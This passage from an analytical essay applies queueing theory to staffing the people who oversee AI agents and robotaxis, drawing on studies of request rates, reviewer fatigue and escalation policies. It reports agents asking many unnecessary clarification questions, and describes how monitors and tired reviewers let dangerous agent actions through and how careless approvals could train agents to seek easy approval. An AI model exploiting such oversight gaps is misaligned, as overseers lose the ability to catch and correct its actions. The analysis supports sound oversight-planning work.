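Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so no federal rule limits how many vehicles one person can assist. A legal minimum number of staff per vehicle would be as easy to check as a nurse-to-patient ratio, even while companies keep their request rates secret. It would also prevent a company from quietly cutting staff below that level to save money.

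But a fixed ratio would be too lax for small fleets and too strict for large ones, just as nurse-to-patient ratios are for small and large hospital units. Suppose every vehicle needs 1.2 minutes of help an hour, as in the illustration, and the law requires one person for every 43 vehicles. The Erlang C formula then gives these results.

| Vehicles | Required staff | Requests that wait |
|---|---|---|
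| 300 | 7 | 69% |
| 3,000 | 70 | 24% |
| 30,000 | 700 | 0.1% |

With β = 1, the smallest fleet would need one person for every 33 vehicles, and the largest would need one for every 46. The ratio would also not let companies reduce staff by building vehicles that need less help, and if it counted the whole fleet, it would require staff for parked cars.

A limit on waiting times seems better suited to this industry. Waymo logs every interaction between its staff and a vehicle, so an auditor could measure waits over several months much more easily than on a hospital ward. Companies could meet the limit with more staff, fewer vehicles or better software.

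Neither rule would ensure that remote assistants give correct advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A regulator that measured only how quickly assistants respond might encourage such mistakes.

### Supervised customer service at Alibaba

Waymo's staff return to a general pool after each request. Alibaba instead tried giving each AI conversation its own human supervisor. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For two weeks, the workers handled all their chats themselves. For the next 17 days, 302 of them supervised an AI agent while the other 345 carried on as before.

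The agent took only standardized problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. Each of its chats had a designated worker, who could watch the conversation and remained responsible for finishing it. The same worker also handled other chats in full.

Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the problem was beyond the agent's ability (a technical escalation) or if the customer showed frustration (an emotional escalation). The worker could also take over a chat without an alert.

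Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But ratings fell substantially for the kinds of chat the agent handled. Workers maintained the quality of service after technical escalations but did less well after emotional ones, where they sent fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, because the software often escalated chats only after frustration had built up. When workers stepped in on their own judgment, they usually did so earlier and limited the damage.

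The supervisors also gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves and switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service became faster and quality stayed about the same.

When each chat is assigned to one supervisor, an escalated chat has to wait for that supervisor even if someone else is free, as with the separate inboxes described earlier. The experiment did not measure this extra waiting. In return, the supervisor may already know the conversation. The control group had no AI agent, so it is not possible to tell from the experiment whether a shared pool would have done better. AI chats were also too small a part of the work to tell how many one person could supervise.

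It does report that in 43% of chats, the customer contacted the platform again about the same problem within seven days. If every repeat contact also had a 43% chance of leading to another, the earlier formula for returning requests would give an average of 1.75 chats per problem.

### How often agents ask for help

Companies and researchers have published more about coding agents than about robotaxis, but they rarely measure exactly what a planner needs. In *TraceDance* (2026), recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 52.4 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, and 5.8 human messages. The first message normally sets the task, so on average no more than about five could be answers to questions. Sessions with another agent, OpenClaw, averaged 22.2 tool calls and 3.3 human messages.

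These counts exclude the automatic messages that an agent's surrounding software sends it, which are labelled as coming from the user. In OpenClaw, these messages made up 69% of all input. A planner who counted them as human work would overestimate the number of interventions more than threefold.

Many human messages don't answer the agent's questions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes a case in which the agent paused to confirm how the user wanted to work. In another, the user stopped an agent that had begun installing software instead of editing a text file. User interruptions like this take up a person's time without passing through a help queue.

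Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study which found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Experienced users approved more actions automatically, but they also interrupted more often when something looked wrong. Greater trust therefore does not remove the need for human attention, and people choose when to do some of the remaining work.

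The request rate can vary several-fold between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three older models in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked about 89 questions, spread over 52% of its sessions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 23 and Gemini asked none. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully, and Claude, which asked fewer questions, completed 11%.

Newer models also differ in how often they ask for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 asked 12% of the time, while no other model exceeded 5%. The user's instructions mattered more than the model. On tasks that required an action, agents asked 78% of the time when the user wanted to review the action first and 16% of the time when the user told them to go ahead.

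Many of the questions were unnecessary. Of the 609 that the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. If real agents behave similarly, a company could greatly reduce its load by improving the questions, without giving agents more freedom, but it would have to know which questions to remove. The simulated users' answers were also unreliable. In one case the agent asked which year was meant, and the users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024.

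The request rate also depends partly on how the system is configured. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. If half of the 52 tool calls in an average session needed approval, a person would have to respond 26 times. Approvals and questions should have separate estimates, because an approval may take two seconds and a question ten minutes.

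Most coding agents are overseen by the person who started them rather than by a shared pool of overseers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. A company with 1,000 employees who each oversee their own agents has 1,000 teams of one and gets none of the efficiency of pooling, though each employee knows the work well.

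Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to learn what people use the agent for and whether the work succeeds, but the time people spend helping agents is still largely unmeasured. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated teams of developers and agents, and found no data on how long developers spend monitoring agents or resolving a request that an agent cannot handle alone. Herbold assumed 2.5 hours of monitoring a week for each supervised agent, and one to four hours for each such request, depending on the developer's skill.

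### Denying an action when nobody answers in time

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a system for controlling AI agents in regulated work that uses the Erlang C formula to size the human team. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. Some constraints block an action, some penalize it, and others pause it until a person decides.

Every constraint of the last kind has a time limit, the "reversibility window", during which someone can undo the action before doing so becomes harder or more expensive. If no decision arrives in time, the system denies the action. In Besanson's example, an agent needs a manager's approval to place an order of €50,000 or more, and the order fails if the manager doesn't decide within 600 seconds.

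The planner compares the mean wait from the Erlang C formula with the window. If the wait is too long, Besanson's options include hiring more operators, blocking the action and escalating earlier. Escalating earlier may not help, because broader escalation rules send more requests to the same people, as Besanson notes elsewhere.

A mean wait shorter than the window also doesn't ensure that requests are decided in time, because operators must finish each decision within the window, not just start it. Besanson's simulation of the purchasing task has two operators who take six minutes per answer on average and are busy about 42% of the time. The Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of 77 seconds, well below the 600-second window. But if answering times are exponentially distributed, about a quarter of requests would still have no decision after 600 seconds, ignoring the small relief to the queue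 when requests expire. Even with unlimited operators, 19% would run out of time because their answers would take more than ten minutes. To get below 19%, the company would have to allow more time or make decisions faster.

Besanson also argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the number of requests is better than hiring. The formula supports this for a very busy team. If two operators are busy 95% of the time, the mean wait is about 56 minutes. Halving the requests cuts it to 1 minute 45 seconds, and adding a third operator cuts it to 2 minutes 10 seconds. At 42% utilization, hiring helps more. A third operator cuts the wait from 77 seconds to 10, while halving the requests cuts it to 17.

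Denial by default prevents a backlog from turning into unsupervised actions, which is a strong reason to adopt it where an action could do serious harm. The harm from denying a request depends on the task. A delayed purchase may be a nuisance, but an agent that cannot get permission to restore a failed service may leave customers without it for hours. Aurora's trucks follow a similar principle when they pull off the road, which is a safe alternative only if there is somewhere to stop. A company that uses this rule should track expired requests as well as waiting times, because automatic denials can make a queue look short.

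### Agents, requests and answering time

The load is the product of three numbers:

R = (number of agents) × (requests per agent per hour) × (hours per answer).

Doubling any of them doubles the load, but they rarely change independently. As agents improve, they ask less often, and they probably stop asking the easy questions first. The questions that remain then take longer to answer.

The earlier example had 1,000 agents, each asking one six-minute question an hour. If the number of agents grows tenfold, each asks a fifth as often and the remaining questions take twice as long, the load is multiplied by 10 × 1/5 × 2 = 4. The table shows the effect of each change, with β = 1 and staff rounded to the nearest whole number.

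| Agents | Requests per agent-hour | Minutes per answer | Load | Overseers | Agents per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 100 | 110 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,032 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 6 | 200 | 214 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 12 | 400 | 420 | 24 |

With ten times as many agents, the company needs 420 overseers, nearly four times as many as before. Each answer takes twice as long, but the larger team halves the wait relative to answering time, so the mean wait stays at about eight seconds.

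Answers can take longer on average without the questions getting harder. If the 80% of requests that disappear took 4.5 minutes on average and the rest took 12, the original average was six minutes, and losing those requests removes only 60% of the work per agent.

A manager who overlooked this and planned for six-minute answers would hire 214 people for a load of 400. If agents stop working while they wait, each question would wait more than four hours, and nearly half of the agents would be idle in the queue. This mistake is easy to make because requests are easy to count. The company should record the total time spent on answers each week, which captures both changes.

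With the same three changes, Waymo's illustrative load of 62 would rise to about 248 at 30,000 vehicles. The company would then need 264 people, instead of the 646 it would need if help per vehicle stayed the same. Reducing help per vehicle would save 382 people, whereas the square-root rule saves only 54 compared with a fixed ratio. McNamara reports that Waymo's request rate per mile has already fallen materially and expects it to keep falling, but gives no figures on whether the remaining requests take longer.

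These figures leave out the time people spend monitoring agents that have not requested help. Herbold assumes 2.5 hours a week per agent, a sixteenth of a working week, so monitoring 10,000 agents would occupy 625 people, more than the 420 who answer questions. This work grows in proportion to the number of agents and does not shrink when they request help less often. Waymo's staff respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously, but if each of its 3,000 vehicles took up a sixteenth of someone's attention, Waymo would need about 188 people on duty just for monitoring.

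## When asking and answering depend on how busy the overseers are

The square-root rule takes the request rate and the mean answering time as given, but both may change when the overseers are busy. In a team of 2,550 with a load of 2,500, each member is busy 98% of the time and gets an average pause of about 7 seconds between six-minute answers, or little more than a minute per hour. In a team of 110 with a load of 100, the average pause is 36 seconds. In general, the average pause is β/√R times the mean answering time, so a large team saves idle time by giving its members less rest between answers.

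### Faster, slower or less careful

*Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed decades of research on how load changes service times and concluded that no single effect dominates. People often speed up at first. Toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge talked less with drivers when traffic backed up, and a model fitted to data from an e-mail contact centre suggested that staff could roughly double their pace when fewer of them were on duty.

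The Erlang C formula would overstate waiting if overseers worked faster when a queue formed, without doing the job worse. If the team of 110 took 10% less time per answer whenever there was a queue, the queue would shrink by about 22 requests per normal answering time instead of 10.

But some of the extra speed comes from skipping work. Bank staff in the review spent less time on each order when they were busy, apparently because they left out tasks such as documentation. Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, warn that hurrying can make congestion worse if it creates rework. In the earlier example, where each answer has a 75% chance of leading to another question, cutting answers from six minutes to five saves almost no time if that chance rises to just 79%.

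People also slow down after long periods of heavy work. Delasay and colleagues cite a hospital study in which staff sped up as load rose but slowed down when the overload lasted, and a call-centre study in which people slowed down as they took more calls without a long gap. In another hospital study, stays got longer as beds filled, then shorter as doctors discharged patients early, and then longer again above 93% occupancy. Some studies found no effect. A company can't tell from these studies how its overseers will react, so it should record answering times along with queue length.

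### One team, two stable states

A slowdown can sustain itself, because slower answers lengthen the queue and a longer queue slows the answers further. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015), in *Service systems with slowdowns*, studied this loop in a large system where some requesters give up waiting. If servers slow down only slightly as load rises, the square-root rule still works but needs a different multiple of the square root. If they slow down sharply, the system switches at random between a calm state, with the short waits of the QED regime, and a congested one.

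The 1,000 agents that stop while they wait can produce the same behaviour. Suppose 110 overseers take six minutes per answer when fewer than 20 requests are waiting, but 20% longer (7 minutes 12 seconds) when 20 or more are. With 20 waiting, the agents still at work send about 97 requests every six minutes, but the overseers finish only 92 instead of 110, so the queue grows. It stops growing at about 65 requests, when so many agents have stopped that the rest send only 92 requests every six minutes. Each request then waits more than four minutes.

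The slowdown raises the share of time that 20 or more requests are waiting from 1.7% to 38%. Starting from a typical calm moment, with 100 agents needing help, the team takes about 13 hours on average to reach the congested state and then about seven hours to get back. A manager would therefore see some good shifts and some terrible ones, with the same people and the same questions. Someone who measured answering times only on a bad shift might conclude that the questions had become harder.

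Six more overseers are enough to remove the second state. At the slower pace, 116 overseers finish 97 requests every six minutes, while the agents still working when 20 requests are waiting send only 96. The queue therefore shrinks at any length, and 20 or more requests are waiting only 1.1% of the time. If a slowdown like this is plausible, β = 1.6 is much safer than β = 1 for this team, although the ordinary formulas show little difference in waiting time between them.

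Priorities don't necessarily help. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) gives an example in which one of two classes of request always goes first and the system has three stable states.

In other systems, a request gets harder to handle while it waits. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (Selen, Adan and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that patients who waited more than six hours for an intensive-care bed then stayed a day longer on average. A question from an AI agent might take longer to answer if the overseer has to find out what has changed since the agent asked.

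In their model, requests that have to wait take longer to serve, which delays the ones behind them. If the load is 20 and delayed requests are served at 70% of normal speed, limiting delays to half of requests takes 29 servers, compared with 23 without the slowdown. Limiting delays to a tenth of requests takes 30, compared with 27. With the slowdown, the stricter target needs only one more server because when fewer requests wait, fewer take longer to serve. This is a good reason not to plan for a high delay probability where waiting makes the work harder.

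Dong and colleagues propose admission control, which means refusing some requests before the system tips into congestion. For AI agents, this amounts to a rule about when they may ask for help.

### Reviewers who tire

Answers can also get worse without taking longer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. A guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions pass without review but gives the reviewer more to read.

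The reviewer is simulated and makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, its capacity. After that, each further review lowers its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan ran it on 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if every action is reviewed |
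|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two-thirds, whatever the capacity. As Turan says, this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it is not evidence about real people. Turan also chose the correct label for each action. When three language-model personas judged the same actions, they agreed only moderately.

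The simulated reviewer works alone and never takes a break. With a capacity of 25, five reviewers could each take 25 of the actions without tiring, and reviewing everything would again be safest. So the result supports adding reviewers as much as reducing reviews. It also means a company can't judge its oversight by the number of actions people approve.

### Skills that fade

Rest may not be enough if overseers gradually lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills it requires. They start from Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for stepping in when something unusual goes wrong. They cite studies in which people who relied on AI thought less critically, and one in which experienced developers treated an agent's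 plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also warn of a feedback loop in which hasty approvals can become training data that teaches agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to follow and authorize as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that these tools help, but that a tired or unpractised person may not use them well. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. They consider this unproven and point out that training on human approval can't fix agents if the approvals are careless.

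The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from self-reports or from tasks such as essay writing. It doesn't show how quickly a professional overseer would lose skill, or how much practice would prevent it. We can, however, calculate how many extra staff the proposed remedies would require. If overseers spent a tenth of their working time doing the underlying work without AI, a team that needs 110 people at their desks would need 123 on shift. If planting known errors among the requests, to check whether overseers notice them, added 5% to the work, the team would need about five more people.

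### A cap on how busy people are

A company that wants to protect its overseers' attention could require that they be busy no more than a share u of the time. The team then needs at least R/u people as well as the R + β√R that the delay target requires. The cap becomes the stricter of the two once

R > (βu/(1 − u))².

| Cap | Load above which it sets headcount, β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Staff under the cap at a load of 10,000 |
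|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8 | 32 | 128 | 11,765 |
| 90% | 20 | 81 | 324 | 11,112 |
| 95% | 90 | 361 | 1,444 | 10,527 |

With β = 1 and a cap of 90%, the cap determines headcount once the load exceeds 81. At a load of 100, it adds only two people to the team of 110. At a load of 10,000, it adds about 1,000 to a team of 10,100. Above a load of 81, headcount grows in proportion to the load, so getting larger no longer reduces the staff the company needs per unit of load.

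A large team doesn't need those extra people at their desks. Under a 90% cap, a load of 2,500 requires 2,778 people. If all of them wait for requests, they get random pauses of about 40 seconds. The company could instead keep 2,550 at their desks and send the other 228 on break in rotation. Each person is still busy 90% of the time overall but gets about 39 minutes of breaks in an eight-hour shift. Fewer than a quarter of requests have to wait, and those wait 7 seconds on average. But one study in Delasay and colleagues' review found that radiologists took twice as long over the first case after a break, which favours a few longer breaks over many short ones.

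Nobody seems to have measured where the cap should be for people who oversee AI agents. The 93% in the hospital study refers to beds, and Turan's capacities are assumptions. A company could plant errors to find out whether its overseers miss more of them late in a shift or after a long run without a pause, and set the cap accordingly.

### When an agent should ask

The request rate also depends on the queue if agents can look for an answer themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search its records, do other work on its task or wait, and it can send a question at any time. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

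Searching gets less promising with each failure, because the answer may not be in the records at all. Let h be the chance that it is there, and f the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

hf(1 − f)ᵏ / (1 − h + h(1 − f)ᵏ).

With h = 0.6 and f = 0.5, this probability is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching as long as this probability, multiplied by the combined cost of the person's answer and the expected wait for it, exceeds the cost of a search. In one of the paper's examples, an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. If the person is available half the time, the agent should stop after five failed searches. If the person is available a quarter of the time, the same formula gives six.

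An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, since it loses nothing while it waits. In another example, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person must answer, from 50% to 75%. Agents that keep working while they wait may therefore need more of the overseers' time, even though each wait does less harm.

The best choice also depends on what the other agents need. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer alone, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. With only these two, the person should help A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should help B first, because A's agent may find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. Scoring each task separately cannot produce this reversal.

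Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above in the worst case. Its cost was also 18% to 31% lower on average than that of simple rules such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. With 48 tasks, its cost was 12% lower than that of a similar policy that ignored how questions delay other agents.

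These savings combine delays, searches and the person's time, so they aren't savings in staff. A trial with language-model agents on purchasing tasks gives a better indication of the load. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, agents using the policy asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks, compared with 4.0 under the policy that ignored congestion. If a help queue's load fell by a quarter in the same way, from 100 to 75, it would need 84 overseers instead of 110. But when the person was always available, agents using the policy also asked all four questions. A well-staffed team is almost always available, so a company shouldn't expect both short waits and the full reduction in questions.

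The trial is small, with ten groups of tasks in each setting, and it uses a scripted person and agents that never misread a document. The model also doesn't let an agent guess and carry on, which is the option that matters most for safety.

### Leaving out questions when everyone is busy

Some companies already adjust how often agents ask for help. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can change the rules for passing customers to a person when it is short of staff.

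To see how much of the safety margin this can replace, suppose that a share d of questions are optional. An agent sends an optional question only if an overseer is free, and otherwise relies on its own judgment. For a load of 100, the next table gives the smallest team in which all overseers are busy at once no more often than in the ordinary team of 110.

| Optional questions | Overseers | Other questions that wait | All questions left out |
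|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 23.7% | 0 |
| 10% | 106 | 23.2% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 103 | 21.8% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 93 | 23.3% | 11.7% |

If a tenth of questions are optional, the company needs 106 overseers instead of 110 and leaves out about one question in 43. If half are optional, it needs 93, a team smaller than the load. But utilization rises from 91% to 92% in the first case and 95% in the second, so a 90% cap on utilization would rule out all three teams.

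In a large team, a small share of optional questions is enough. In the diffusion model, leaving them out makes the queue shrink faster without changing anything while overseers are free. The probability that everyone is busy becomes

1 / (1 + (β + d√R)Φ(β)/φ(β)).

When d√R = 1, a β of 0.6 gives the same 22% as a β of 1 in the ordinary rule. Reaching d√R = 1 requires 10% of questions to be optional at a load of 100, but only 1% at a load of 10,000. At the larger load, the margin then falls from 100 people to 60.

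Whether this is acceptable depends on how well the agent can tell which questions are optional. The rule drops optional questions only when the overseers are busy, and if a fault affects many agents at once, the agents' judgment is least reliable at those times.

A company may be able to spend money instead of taking that risk. In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) studied a chatbot that passes unsolved requests to a person. Their policy spends more on the chatbot's attempts as the person's queue grows, while learning which kinds of request the extra spending helps with. The person still has a minimum load, made up of the requests that the chatbot can't solve at any price.

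### When the AI becomes less reliable

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an AI system whose error rate sometimes rises. A controller receives a risk score for each task and escalates the task to a person if the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the delay it causes to others. A longer queue raises the cost of delay, so the controller escalates fewer tasks. When the AI becomes less reliable, the controller escalates more tasks if the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

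In simulation, this policy cut total cost by 55% compared with a fixed threshold and reduced severe errors from 41% to 2.5%. This comparison makes the policy look better than it is, because the fixed threshold gave reviewers little to do, with an average queue of only 0.2 tasks. A policy that reacted to the queue but not to changes in reliability got most of the benefit. Reacting to reliability as well cut the cost by another 3.5% and severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

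The capacity condition is more useful for staffing. Some tasks are too risky to leave to the AI, and these set a minimum workload that no escalation policy can safely reduce. If the long-run average of this workload exceeds the team's capacity, either the queue grows without limit or the AI handles tasks it shouldn't.

Meeting this condition on average isn't enough if the bad periods are long. Suppose the minimum load is 80 for four-fifths of the time and 180 for the rest. The average is 100, so 110 overseers meet the condition. But if the AI stays unreliable for five hours, about 3,500 requests pile up, and the team needs nearly 12 hours to clear them. Wang and Rachev's simulated bad periods last five minutes on average, although they note that retraining a model can take hours or weeks. For bad periods that long, the company needs about 194 people (with β = 1) to handle the higher load,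 or it has to stop some of the agents until someone fixes the fault.

### Checking what the AI has drafted

Overseers may spend much of their time reviewing finished work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare tasks that people do themselves with tasks that an AI drafts and people check. If an error gets past the reviewer, the task comes back later for repair. The AI reduces the load only if

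review time + (chance of a missed error × repair time) < time to do the task by hand.

In one example, a person needs an hour to do the task, or half an hour to review a draft. Reviewers miss an error in 15% of drafts, and each missed error takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. Review and repair together average 51 minutes per task, so a draft that takes almost no effort to produce saves only 15% of the work.

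With a single reviewer, drafts can lengthen waits even though they save time, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. If doing every task by hand would keep the reviewer busy half the time, switching to drafts raises the mean wait from 33 minutes to 42. Above 76% utilization, drafts shorten the wait because the time they save outweighs the variability they add. Longer waits are therefore mainly a problem for small teams, since large teams usually run well above that level and a long repair occupies only one of their many people.

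Congestion also changes how carefully people check. In the model, a reviewer reads a draft only if its risk of error justifies delaying the tasks behind it. When risky drafts become more common, they take up more of the reviewer's time, and the risk needed to justify checking rises from 11% to 33%. Drafts with a one-in-four chance of an error then pass unread. Wang and Rachev's controller instead lowers this threshold when reliability falls, because they assume the added risk outweighs the added congestion. Which happens in practice probably depends on how much spare capacity the reviewers have.

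An overloaded team can use AI drafts to get its load below capacity, but it may have to use them for most of its work. Suppose 110 people face a load of 120 when they do everything by hand. With the 15% saving, at least 56% of tasks must start as drafts for the queue to settle. If each review took four minutes longer without catching more errors, even drafting every task would not be enough.
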